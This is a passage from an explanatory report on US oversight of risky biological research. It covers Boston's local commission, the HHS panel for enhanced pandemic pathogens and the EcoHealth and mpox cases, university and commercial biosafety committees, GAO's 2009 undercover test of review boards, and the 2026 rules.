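The city also receives reports of accidents that fall outside the federal system. Boston University's *April 28, 2020 Meeting Minutes* (2020) describe four incidents over two weeks that had been, or were about to be, reported to the commission. One was a needle injury involving a drug-resistant bacterium, which NIH did not require the university to report because the bacterium was not genetically modified. The minutes record only one of the four incidents as reported to NIH.

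These minutes would have satisfied Hammond on most points. They list the microbes, the biosafety level and the vote counts. In one case, members told a scientist to use a finer needle and to answer the questions about potential misuse, which were blank on the application. The university had been posting minutes since 2009, 16 years before NIH required it. The city may deserve some credit, but it only required the university to file minutes with the commission.

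The BSL-4 permit shows that a slow review can address risks early. The Boston Biosafety Committee went through 18 documents in eleven meetings, sending comments back until it was satisfied with each one. One condition was a plan, acceptable to the commission, for isolating anyone exposed to a dangerous microbe. The committee raised this before the work began, whereas in Wisconsin the dispute over such a plan began only after an accident.

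That review took more than a year, and BSL-4 research did not start until 2018, according to slides from the Boston Public Health Commission (2021). The city was not solely responsible for the delay, since the university also needed CDC approval and had spent years on lawsuits and risk assessments. Expertise was also a difficulty, and the Boston Biosafety Committee itself asked the city to hire a consultant who knew BSL-4 work. For BSL-3 projects like Saeed's, the formal wait is 30 days. Universities can be slow to review research too. In 2010, a Boston University task force called the university's own committee "unnecessarily slow".

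Some of the city's requests also produced little. When the city recommended that Boston University provide a safety manual and training files for one facility, the university replied that it would keep them on site for review as needed. An inspector would have to visit to read them.

The university has publicly defended the commission's review. During the 2022 dispute, Robert Davey, a microbiologist at the laboratory, described it as "a completely independent look at anything that's about to be done". A natural objection is that a second review of the same containment plan takes time and adds no safety. No figures on accidents before and after the 2006 rules settle whether that is true.

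Muchohi's *Boston Biosafety Update* lists public confidence among the city's stated goals. Gillum and Vogel observed that the approval did not prevent the outcry over the hybrid virus. But it meant that a body outside the university had the team's application and could compare it with what the scientists had done.

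## The federal panel for enhanced pathogens, 2017 to 2024

The federal review process that Boston University did not seek for its hybrid coronavirus grew out of the bird flu dispute. In October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Such experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger properties. NIH found 21 projects that contained them. The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), set up a panel to judge the most dangerous proposals before they received funding. By the end of 2024 the panel had reviewed four projects.

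### How a proposal reached the panel

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2017) defined which research the panel could review. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely to be highly transmissible, with wide and uncontrollable spread among people, and likely to be highly virulent, causing a lot of serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if it resulted from an increase in a microbe's transmissibility or virulence. The framework excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous, and changes that scientists made for disease surveillance or vaccine production.

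A proposal then went through these steps:

1. Scientific reviewers judge whether the research is sound. Weak proposals go no further.
2. A programme officer at the funding agency looks for work that might involve an enhanced pathogen. At NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID), which funds most research of this kind, the officer passes possible cases to a committee of the institute's own staff.
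3. That committee decides whether the research is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen. If the answer is no, the panel never sees the proposal.
4. If the answer is yes, the agency refers the proposal to the HHS panel, with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks.
5. The panel applies eight criteria and advises the agency to fund the work, fund it with changes, or not fund it.
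6. The agency decides. It does not have to follow the advice, but it must report its decision to HHS and the White House science office.

The panel's eight criteria covered questions that the Madison biosafety committee did not have to consider in 2011. The panel asked whether the benefits to society justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question equally well, and whether the research was ethical. It had to advise against funding any proposal that failed even one criterion.

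The panel was also somewhat separate from the funder. White House guidance had suggested placing such reviews in an office that does not report to the head of the agency seeking to fund the research, and HHS gave the job to its emergency preparedness office, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). But the funder still decided what to send to the panel.

### Four referrals

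All four referrals came from NIAID. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the department's own account, gives the results, and GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) covers the first three.

| Referred | Subject | Panel's advice | What NIAID did | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Fund, with changes | Released the money in 2019 | Details of the grant |
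| 2018 | Spread of bird flu viruses between mammals | Fund, with changes | Released the money in 2019 | Details of the grant |
| 2019 | Influenza research centres | Do not fund the enhanced-pathogen part as proposed (ASPR); fund with extra safeguards (GAO) | Funded only the rest | Details of the part it funded |
| 2024 | Not disclosed | Do not fund the enhanced-pathogen part as proposed | Funded nothing | Only that the review took place |

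The panel cleared two existing projects, which NIH had first funded in 2013 and the pause had interrupted. None of the later proposals that reached the panel led NIAID to fund work on an enhanced pathogen. So the panel did not automatically approve the few projects it saw.

The two accounts of the 2019 referral may be compatible, because the panel could have rejected the original design while listing safeguards that would make it acceptable. But if GAO's version is right, NIH was more cautious than its reviewers, and the panel may not have turned anything down until 2024. The panel's written advice would show what it decided, but HHS does not publish it.

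HHS also kept the members' names secret. The framework lists the fields the panel should cover, including biosafety, law and ethics. The chair told GAO that the members were HHS officials with suitable expertise, but GAO could not check this. The chair said secrecy protected members' privacy and the integrity of the review, and officials said some staff had received threats because people thought they were involved in gain-of-function research.

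Threats are a good reason to withhold names, but they don't explain why HHS also withheld the members' qualifications. NIH publishes how it selects its ordinary grant reviewers and what expertise they need. HHS gave GAO other reasons for not explaining how the panel applied its criteria, mainly that it needed to protect scientists' unpublished ideas and let reviewers speak freely. Those are stronger reasons for withholding details of a single proposal than for withholding the panel's general method.

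GAO read the files on the two approved projects and found that NIAID had written conditions into the grants, such as extra reporting, that were consistent with the panel's advice. The advice had an effect in those cases even though it was non-binding. The greater worry was what happened to proposals the panel never saw.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

In May 2014 NIAID awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studies how diseases emerge from wildlife. The grant, eventually worth $3.7 million, was for research on the risk from bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose work it was supposed to monitor.

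Two years later, NIAID staff read in a progress report that the researchers had made hybrid coronaviruses, and asked EcoHealth whether the funding pause applied. EcoHealth replied that the work was very unlikely to produce anything able to cause disease. It also promised to stop the experiments and tell NIAID immediately if a hybrid grew much faster than certain benchmarks. In July 2016 NIAID accepted that the pause did not apply and made this promise a condition of the grant.

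In 2018, with the panel in place, NIAID reviewed the grant again and decided not to refer it. NIH officials told GAO that the bat viruses did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen because nobody had shown that they could infect people. The officials also said they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans.

The decision was defensible under the framework's wording, but under the first reason, a lack of evidence becomes grounds for an exemption. Researchers usually lack data on how a newly discovered virus behaves in people. NIH officials acknowledged this when they told GAO that they had chosen growth as a warning sign because so little was known about the new viruses' virulence and transmissibility.

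In the grant's fifth year, EcoHealth had to notify NIAID immediately if an experiment produced a virus whose growth exceeded the natural strain's by more than one log (tenfold). Further research on such a virus might then need the panel's review. The rule was a sensible backup for a forecast that could be wrong, but it depended on EcoHealth to report the result and on NIAID to notice if no report came.

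EcoHealth's report on that year was due by the end of September 2019 but arrived on 3 August 2021. The HHS Office of Inspector General's January 2023 audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, found no sign that NIH had asked for the report before July 2021, although department policy required staff to follow up within 30 days. Yet in the meantime NIH had terminated, reinstated and then suspended the grant, and had written to EcoHealth several times about other missing documents.

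When NIH finally read the report, it concluded that one experiment had exceeded the tenfold limit. EcoHealth denied that the virus had shown enhanced growth and said it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. If they did, NIAID had received results from the experiment well before the missing report was due and had not acted on them.

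EcoHealth also said it had filed the late report on time. The auditors found that EcoHealth had started a draft in NIH's online system in July 2019, but they found no evidence that it had submitted the report. They agreed with NIH that a line in an annual report is not immediate notification, but also found that NIH had never clearly explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should give notice.

The audit covered three EcoHealth grants totaling about $8 million, and NIAID had referred none of them. For the second grant, staff noticed a possible enhanced pathogen in the application on 30 April 2020, asked EcoHealth for details, and decided a week later that the framework did not apply. They never took the question to the institute's own committee, although they were supposed to "err on the side of inclusion" under NIAID's procedures. Yet they were worried enough to add a condition that EcoHealth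 stop work and report certain results. A project that needs such a condition surely merits discussion in committee. For the third grant, NIAID said it had checked the application but gave the auditors no other record of considering a referral.

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, told The Intercept (2023) that the audit revealed "serious deficiencies" that needed urgent correction. That fairly describes how NIH monitored the grant. But the auditors did not judge whether NIAID should have referred any of the research, a scientific question they considered beyond their expertise. They recommended that NIH check whether NIAID staff were following the instruction to err on the side of inclusion. NIH generally agreed with the recommendations.

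### The mpox experiment at NIH

NIH also runs its own laboratories. The framework applied to them from the start, but NIH did not require its internal reviewers to check in-house proposals for enhanced pathogens until September 2022, according to GAO.

That same month, Science magazine published an article in which Bernard Moss, a veteran poxvirus researcher at NIAID, described a plan to study what makes mpox (formerly monkeypox) severe by putting genes from a more lethal type of the virus into a milder one. The more lethal type kills about 10% of the people it infects and is a select agent. The milder type, which caused the 2022 outbreak, rarely kills and is not a select agent.

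The House Energy and Commerce Committee began asking about the plan that October. It lists three occasions in 2023 when officials or Moss told it that nobody had "formally proposed" or "planned" the experiment: an HHS letter in April, a letter from Moss in June, and written statements from Moss and two NIH officials in September. But the House committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024) notes that NIH's biosafety committee had approved the project on 30 June 2015 and recorded the approval in its minutes.

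HHS acknowledged the approval only after the House committee threatened a subpoena. In a June 2024 interim report, the committee's Republican staff accused HHS, NIH and NIAID of having "repeatedly obstructed and misled" the committee. An HHS spokesperson replied that the experiment "was never conducted", according to The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. According to the House report, HHS had produced no documents to support this, and NIH had withdrawn the approval only after the committee started asking questions.

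One party's staff wrote the report, but its central finding is based on NIH's own minutes. The minutes show that the officials' statements were wrong, but not whether anyone meant to deceive Congress. The officials may have forgotten an approval from years before, or never known about it.

Nobody has produced evidence that the experiment took place. It is hard to prove that it did not, but HHS could have offered more than a denial. Because the lethal type is a select agent, federal regulators should have had a description of the laboratory's work with it. That description and the laboratory's notebooks could have supported HHS's account.

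The federal panel probably would not have seen the project. The approval came two and a half years before the framework, which covered research that an agency was still considering for funding. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project* also reported that the work fell outside the rules because mpox did not count as a pathogen with pandemic potential. That explanation is incomplete because the framework's definition also covered the virus that an experiment might create. The House report estimated that the experiment could have produced a virus that killed 10% to 15% of those infected. It would have been harder to decide whether the hybrid was likely to be "highly" transmissible, and the framework gave no figure for that.

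In July 2024 the leaders of the House committee concluded that NIAID "cannot be trusted to oversee its own research of pathogens". Congress had no outside reviewer to ask about the work. The same agency had employed the scientist, paid for the laboratory, run the biosafety committee that approved the work and answered Congress's questions. One case of misinformation is not enough to show that the biosafety committee's review was poor.

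### The 2023 recommendations and the 2024 policy

GAO's 2023 report found that the framework fell short on two of the five criteria GAO had earlier applied to the select agent programme, transparency and the ability to perform reviews. The main problem was the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which HHS had never defined. One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean more likely than not, and others certain. On either reading, a funder could choose not to refer an experiment for review even if it had a 30% chance of creating a pandemic pathogen.

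Officials at HHS and the CDC agreed that a clearer definition would help. NIH officials said the criteria were already well defined, though NIAID had written its own guide to help staff apply them. GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase and publish more about the panel's expertise and methods. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that HHS had not carried out either recommendation by December 2025.

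The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the outside board that had reviewed the bird flu papers, was more concerned with the definition of a dangerous pathogen. It had been evaluating the framework since February 2022 at the government's request. In its draft report, the board warned that focusing too much on pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could lead officials to overlook some research. It wanted the rules to cover pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

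Instead of forecasting what an experiment will create, regulators can list the pathogens that need review, as the select agent rules do. A list is easier to apply, but somebody has to think of each danger in advance. In April 2021 an official at one institution voluntarily told the CDC about planned research that could enhance the Covid-19 virus. That November the CDC responded by adding hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to its list. The new entry did not cover Boston University's hybrid, which contained nothing from the original SARS virus. The CDC did not list the Covid-19 virus itself, because that would have slowed testing and the development of treatments.

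In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy that combined the rules on enhanced pathogens with those on dual-use research. It made three changes that bear on referral:

- **Who looks first.** The scientist had to make an initial assessment, and the university's institutional review entity had to check it. The funder then made its own assessment, and the most dangerous proposals still needed a review by the department.
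- **How dangerous the pathogen must be.** The policy dropped the requirement that a pathogen be "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. It was enough that the pathogen could probably spread widely and uncontrollably and cause moderate to severe disease.
- **How likely the result must be.** "Reasonably anticipated" now meant that experts would expect the result with a "non-trivial likelihood". The experiment with a 30% chance would clearly have qualified.

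The policy also left out much routine work. In its guidance for researchers, Texas Tech University lists some basic studies of how viruses behave in cells and animals as outside the most dangerous category, as long as the studies avoid certain higher-risk methods.

The new definitions dealt with much of what GAO and the board had criticised. The extra reviews would also have given a university a formal reason to consider a project like Boston's before it started. But the scientist now made the first judgement, and had the most to gain from finding that no further review was needed. The institution and the funder could correct that judgement only if they checked it independently.

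There was little chance to see whether the policy worked. It was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month a presidential order called for a replacement. In June, NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function projects until the new rules were ready. The rules came in July 2026 and provided for an independent body to replace the HHS panel (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

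### Few referrals or few dangerous projects

The 21 projects that NIH found in 2014 and the four later referrals fell under different rules. The pause applied to any expected increase in the danger of three kinds of virus in mammals. The framework applied only if the result was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, so a sharp drop in numbers was to be expected.

Scientists who defend the system argue that there may have been few referrals because few projects were dangerous. Some evidence supports this. In 2016 the national advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration, the other HHS agencies that GAO asked, said they did not usually fund research on enhanced pathogens or had never done so. The prospect of a long review may also have discouraged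 scientists from applying, much as David Ho at Columbia scaled back a project because of how officials might react. That would reduce the number of dangerous experiments, but it would probably also prevent some useful research.

The number of referrals cannot settle the argument, because it depends on both how many projects qualified and what share of them the funder referred. NIAID's four referrals would be every qualifying project if only four qualified, but one in ten if 40 did.

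The easiest evidence to collect would be how many proposals programme officers flagged, how many of those reached NIAID's committee, and how many the committee decided not to refer. A committee that had referred four of 200 proposals would raise different questions from one that had considered only five. Some relevant data exist. GAO reviewed agency figures on higher-risk pathogen projects for 2017 to 2024, and HHS reports such numbers to other parts of the government but not to the public.

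A better test would be a second review of proposals that NIAID did not refer. Two groups of experts with no NIH funding would separately apply the framework's definition to the original applications, without knowing the results of the research. If the groups disagreed with each other as often as with NIAID, the definition would be more at fault than the staff.

The sample would have to be large or well chosen. If the experts read 100 random proposals and found none that NIAID should have referred, the true share could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 in every 1,000. It would therefore make sense for them to read every proposal that staff had flagged, plus a random sample of the rest to find any that staff had missed.

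Outsiders cannot run this test without HHS's help, because the department does not publish proposals it declined to fund, and its public grant database gives only summaries of those it funded. In 2026 GAO again recommended that HHS publish more about its risk reviews. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would work towards openness about the extent of higher-risk research.

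## Who staffs and pays for review: university and commercial committees

Local committees, rather than federal panels, decide whether most biological research that needs a safety review can go ahead. Their members usually depend on someone with a stake in the decision. University reviewers judge their colleagues' work and the projects that bring in grants for their employer, while reviewers at commercial firms judge the work of their firm's customers.

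### An untenured chair at Virginia Tech

Zach Adelman was a young insect geneticist when he joined Virginia Tech's biosafety committee in 2007. He became its chair after NIH ordered a re-evaluation of research on campus. At the time he was still seeking tenure, a permanent post that required the approval of more senior academics. As chair, he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short, and he told Undark that these conversations could become confrontational.

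At meetings, the committee considered the scientist's experience, the laboratory space and the staff's training. Adelman sent unfamiliar proposals to reviewers at other institutions, which probably made the reviews more independent as well as better informed, since an outside reviewer has less to fear from offending a senior colleague of the chair.

Adelman found the job gruelling but rewarding, and he became convinced that committees can work if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university. The confrontations evidently did not end his career, since he was a professor at Texas A&M by 2022. But this is only one person's account, and he took over after NIH had already intervened. An untenured chair without a recent order from the main funder might have found it much harder to refuse a senior colleague.

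Rutgers biologist Richard Ebright thinks the conflict of interest is inherent, because the institution that wants to do the research also evaluates it. Yet he has sat on his own university's committee for 20 years and says it functions well. These views are compatible, because a conflict of interest makes poor review more likely but conscientious members can resist it.

The three New York meetings that Undark observed are modest evidence that university committees examine the substance of safety precautions. At NYU Langone Health, members discussed whether a laboratory's precautions were adequate for a strain of the Covid-19 virus adapted to infect mice. The questions at New York Medical College about the containment level, and at Columbia about keeping two coronaviruses apart, were just as specific. A committee that only wanted to complete the paperwork would have had no reason to ask such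 questions.

The reviewers knew a journalist was listening. The meeting was entirely online, but NYU Langone made the reporter attend from a conference room in midtown Manhattan. It also sent a press officer, a biosafety administrator and a member of its legal office to sit in the room. A spokesperson said any member of the public would have had to attend in person.

### Staff, money and training

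Adelman's other condition, support from the university, is often missing. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey, found that 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee to support the biosafety committee. The figure was 86% for committees that review animal research and 85% for those that review research on people. The survey's abstract gives no sample size or response rate, so the gap between the committees is more informative than the exact percentages. Part of the gap may reflect workload, since an institution with few genetic engineering projects may not need a full-time employee for them.

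In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) asked more directly about dual-use research. In March and April 2024 they sent a questionnaire to 1,096 people drawn from the main professional association and NIH's list of committee contacts. They received 541 full or partial replies (49%) and kept the 520 from the United States.

Of the 392 survey respondents who gave the size of their institution's biosafety and biosecurity team, 22% said it had one member or none, and 35% said it had five or more. Small teams are probably more common than that, because the survey counted people rather than institutions, and an institution with a large team could appear several times.

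| Size of team | Workplace does dual-use research | Workplace reviews more than the dual-use policy requires | Average rating of system for reporting violations (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 17% | 45% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 21% | 49% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 43% | 66% | 3.8 |
| 5 or more | 56% | 56% | 4.0 |

More staff may produce better oversight, but these figures do not establish that, because an institution with a lot of risky research will also hire more people and have more reason to review borderline projects. The ratings are the opinions of biosafety staff, many of whom help to run the system they are rating. The survey did not measure how many dangerous projects a team caught. The most worrying figure is probably the 14% in the top row, because it means some institutions do dual-use research with a single person responsible for its safety and security.

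Respondents also rated the money available for oversight, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). University staff gave average ratings of 2.9 for select agents, 2.1 for dual-use research and 1.8 for enhanced pandemic pathogens, the research that a federal panel considered most dangerous. Gillum and colleagues suggest that the ratings may differ because the select agent rules are law, whereas the other two policies were conditions of federal funding. If so, universities spend first on the rules that can get them fined.

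Sixty-three respondents said that their workplace did research that might generate an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The federal panel had reviewed only four projects by the end of that year. The numbers are not directly comparable, since several respondents may have described the same laboratory, some of the work may have had other funders, and some respondents may have read the definition loosely. Still, the difference is another reason to check proposals that funders decided not to refer to the panel.

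Training is harder to assess because the surveys that found many committees did not train their members date from 2002 to 2010. Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, warns of a more basic problem, which is that institutions are not replacing their ageing workforce. In his 2024 survey, 49% of those who gave their age were over 50, which is consistent with this warning, but more than half of the respondents skipped the question.

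Staff may also hesitate to use the expertise they have. Participants in a March 2026 workshop, described in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, said that raising a concern could damage their relationships at work or get them a reputation for being obstructive. As a result, some warnings come late, softened or not at all. As an untenured chair, Adelman faced much the same pressure.

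Gillum contributed to the 2024 survey, the essay and the workshop paper, and has worked in biosafety for more than 30 years. He knows the field well, but his profession would benefit from the bigger budgets and greater authority he recommends. Evidence from people outside the profession would strengthen the case.

### Committees for hire

A clinic that tests a gene therapy or a genetically engineered vaccine may need approval from a biosafety committee but lack the staff to form one. Since about 2016, a few firms have offered to run committees for such clinics. Undark reported in 2022 that three firms together maintained more than 1,000 committees. One of them, Clinical Biosafety Services, had a single client when Chris Jenkins founded it in February 2017 and ran more than 500 committees five years later. Jenkins said in November 2021 that clients paid about $6,000 a year and committee members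 received about $150 per meeting.

Its competitor Advarra contracts a core group of experts who each serve on hundreds of committees, and adds local people from a network that covers every major American city. In 2022 it aimed to review a proposal within six business days. NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* require the clinic itself to register the committee, which must include at least two local members with no connection to the clinic. NIH also wants evidence that the committee knows the site's laboratory conditions and staff training, and that somebody on site has the authority to carry out its instructions.

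Advarra's *Why Institutions Should Consider an Externally Administered IBC* argues that specialists in gene transfer trials can review them more efficiently and more consistently across sites. These specialists also don't have to worry that their decisions will affect their tenure. But an expert who misjudges a product may repeat the mistake at every site that tests it, whereas separate local committees would have several chances to notice the problem.

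More firms have since entered the industry. In August 2026, NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committees with current registrations* listed committees run by at least six firms, including Advarra, WCG and Sabai Global. Clinical Biosafety Services is now a subsidiary of Sabai, according to a page in the business directory LeadIQ, *Clinical Biosafety Services, a subsidiary of Sabai Global Employee Directory*. The register gives no totals by firm, so it does not show how much the industry has grown since 2022. Reviews may have become faster. In an undated case study, Advarra reports that reviews took an average of four business days for one client with eight sites.

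Commercial committees are now easier to check than many university committees were when Undark asked for minutes in 2021. On its *IBC Meeting Minutes* page, WCG posts the minutes of every review by the committees it runs, usually within two weeks of the meeting. NIH requires institutions to post minutes, so WCG deserves credit mainly for posting them quickly.

The main objection to these firms is that they could lose customers to more lenient competitors if they often reject proposals. Daniel Eisenman, who ran Advarra's biosafety services, replied that nobody's pay depends on what a committee decides, and that pressure to approve bad proposals would ruin the firm's reputation and make its reviews less valuable. Gillum worried instead that hired members might not truly represent the institution or the community. Firms had even asked him, a prominent biosafety expert, to serve as a community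 member. He still believed the firms were meeting NIH's requirements.

Eisenman's first point answers only part of the objection. A flat fee removes the individual reviewer's reason to approve a particular study, but the firm still wants the client to come back. AI developers that choose and pay their own auditors give them a similar incentive. The main difference at a university is that researchers cannot easily switch committees. Adelman's senior colleagues could argue with him, and perhaps hurt his career, but they could not easily take their laboratory research elsewhere.

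A clinic can often choose which committee reviews its study. WCG tells institutions that they may use their own committee, a commercial one or both, and that they decide which one reviews each study. NIH's register lists the Norfolk branch of Alliance for Multispecialty Research three times, under Advarra, WCG and Clinical Biosafety Services. The explanation is probably innocent, since a clinic that joins several large trials may have to use the firm chosen for each trial. But a clinic with three registered committees could also send its next study to the least demanding one.

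These firms mostly review gene transfer trials, where the stakes are usually lower than in pathogen research. The concerns include spills, waste and patients who shed an engineered virus. At a January 2026 meeting with NIH, staff from Sabai described trials ranging from minimal to more significant biosafety risk (NIH, 2026). They warned that less committee review could leave a gap, because the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) oversight of these trials does not cover biosafety. They also said that trials were moving to smaller, less experienced clinics that would benefit from a committee's help.

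Sabai sells that help, so it has an interest in recommending it, but the point about inexperienced clinics is plausible. The firm's offer to new sites suggests that some of them have a lot to learn. Sabai Global (2026) advertises a programme that prepares a site for its first committee meeting, starting with an introductory call and a video of about 20 minutes, and promises to speed up the start of the study.

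### The 2009 undercover test

Nobody appears to have tested whether a commercial biosafety committee would approve a dangerous proposal. The nearest evidence comes from institutional review boards, which approve research on people and have a longer commercial history. These boards judge the risk to participants and whether they have given informed consent, while biosafety committees judge containment and the risk to staff and the public. But both review a written plan before the work starts, and some of each sell their reviews to the organisations whose research they judge.

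GAO tested the boards between January 2008 and March 2009, and Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, described the results to a House subcommittee. His investigators invented a medical device company and a gel for women recovering from surgery. They proposed that an assistant pour a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen while the surgeon was out of the room. Their application was deliberately vague and left 97.5% of the gel's contents unexplained. It included a fake CV and medical licence, and the gel closely matched the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices.

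The investigators looked online for independent boards, chose three that seemed to require little initial paperwork, and sent the application to all three. They communicated with the boards only by email and fax.

Two of the boards recognized the risks. A manager at one worried that the gel could cause infection or sepsis, and the board asked for the results of the animal tests that the application mentioned. A member of the other called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said that the board had voted unanimously against it. GAO withdrew the application from both because it could not answer their questions.

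The third board approved the study by seven votes to none. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), identifies it as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level but did not ask for the animal results. Its main reviewer judged the gel "probably very safe". The chair relied on this advice and voted yes without reading the full application. Coast also accepted a claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, though a search of the agency's public database would have shown that the claim was false.

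None of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence, although the licence was dated 1990 and Virginia requires doctors to renew theirs every two years. The two careful boards recognised that the study was dangerous but did not notice that the doctor and the company did not exist. Judging risk and detecting fraud are different skills, so a reviewer who is good at one can be poor at the other.

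GAO also tested the government's side of the system. It registered a fake review board with HHS, with a dog as the board's president. The board advertised "Fast Approval!" and received a real application from a company that wanted to add a clinic to a surgical trial, as well as enquiries from five other companies. HHS then approved the fake device company's formal promise to follow the rules on human research, which companies must make before they can receive federal money for such research.

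HHS officials said three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 such promises a month and did not check whether the information was true. They argued that a fraud would be discovered when the company applied for federal funding. GAO had not applied for any, so it did not test that claim.

### Coast's defence and collapse

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the subcommittee that the firm had followed FDA rules, which did not require it to check a doctor's licence, and had never received a fraudulent application before. He still maintained that the gel was safe. He gave nearly the same answer about the conflict of interest as Eisenman would 13 years later, saying that the board members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the money the company made.

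The company's marketing makes that separation harder to believe. Coast had sent GAO's fake company a coupon for a free review worth $1,300, with the slogan "coast through your next study". In the small print, Coast invited customers to try it and a rival board at the same time. Dueber called this ordinary promotion and said the firm had stopped using the coupon.

Representative Edward Markey said that Coast's own records showed it had approved all 356 proposals it reviewed in five years, with one dissenting vote out of 2,492. Dueber disputed the figure, saying that Coast had approved more studies but that later audits had overturned some of the approvals. A perfect approval rate is weak evidence of lax review, because a demanding board could send every bad proposal back until the applicant fixed it, but the near absence of dissent is slightly stronger evidence.

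FDA inspectors had visited Coast four times before the test. After the last visit, the agency sent a warning letter in March 2008 about misuse of a fast-track procedure, and Coast promised to correct it. That autumn the board approved the imaginary gel. Joanne Less of the FDA said that inspectors generally spent a few days at a board and followed two or three studies through its files. Such an inspection can show whether a board voted and kept minutes, as Coast had in GAO's case, but it is much less likely to show that the chair had not read the application.

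Less also pointed out that a real study of this kind would have needed the FDA's approval as well as the board's, so Coast was not supposed to be the only barrier between the gel and a patient. But the company would have had to submit the study to the FDA, and GAO's company claimed the agency had already cleared the device. A real company could also have ignored the two rejections. In 2002 the government considered making researchers disclose earlier decisions by other boards, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that shopping for a lenient board was not a significant problem.

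Soon after the test became public, Coast agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to let no new participants join existing ones, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). PharmaTimes' *Beleaguered Coast IRB calls it a day as clients jump ship* reported that the restrictions affected about 300 studies and 3,000 researchers. The biotechnology company Genentech was among the customers that left, according to The Gray Sheet's *Coast IRB closes doors* (2009). By the end of April, Coast was closing and handing its work to another commercial board.

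This partly supports Eisenman's argument that a firm's reputation matters. Customers left Coast after GAO exposed it. Before that, Coast's speed had been a selling point, and one client praised it as the quickest board in seven years of experience. Fear of a bad reputation can restrain a reviewer only if someone is likely to find out that its reviews are bad.

### What planted applications can measure

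It is hard to measure how much risk reviewers catch, mainly because nobody has a full list of the risky projects. A planted application avoids this problem because the testers write it and know in advance that a competent reviewer should object. They can also send the same application to several reviewers, as GAO did, and attribute differences in the results to the reviewers.

GAO's test was too small to estimate a failure rate. The investigators chose boards with light paperwork, which may have made an approval more likely. Even if they had chosen at random, one approval out of three would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Two of the three commercial boards correctly withheld approval, and the test included no university boards, so it cannot show that commercial review is worse.

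A larger test could be much more informative. If 30 randomly chosen biosafety committees received an application that proposed too low a containment level, and 27 objected, the share of all committees that would object to that kind of mistake would probably lie between 73% and 98%. The result would still be weak evidence of how well committees catch subtler dangers or judge a proposal from a famous colleague.

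Such tests are rare partly because they require deception. Reviewers waste time on a fake study, and the testers risk prosecution. Kutz said that after Coast complained, an FDA investigator had gone to federal prosecutors about GAO's fake company. University committees are also harder to deceive than commercial boards, because their applications come from scientists the members may know. An outsider would need a researcher at the university to submit the application, and probably the consent of someone senior there.

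Federal agencies have not filled the gap with other methods. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reported that HHS oversaw about 2,300 American boards, and that one of its agencies aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. According to Penn Medicine's *The Problem*, GAO also concluded that the responsible agencies had not assessed how effective the boards were. By then, a small number of independent boards were reviewing nearly half of the research on experimental treatments, according to BioPharm International's *IRBs Need More Monitoring*. In October 2023, nearly 15 years after Coast's unanimous vote, a committee that advises the health secretary on research with people approved recommendations for measuring the boards' effectiveness (SACHRP, 2023).

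## The 2026 US rules on high-risk biology research

In the summer of 2026 the US government proposed fixes for several weaknesses that auditors, reporters and activists had found in biological review. A White House policy dated 20 July bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Unlike the 2017 framework, it also allows random audits of scientists' statements that their projects fall outside the rules. A draft that NIH published on 19 August would replace the Guidelines and give biosafety committees much more to review.

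### The order behind the policy

The July policy carries out Executive Order 14292, which President Donald Trump signed on 5 May 2025. According to LegisTrack's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order told agencies to stop funding certain risky research abroad, suspend some of it at home and write new rules. The next month, NIH issued a notice, which the University of Maine quotes, ending support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign organisations in countries "of concern" or with inadequate oversight, and suspending the rest. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

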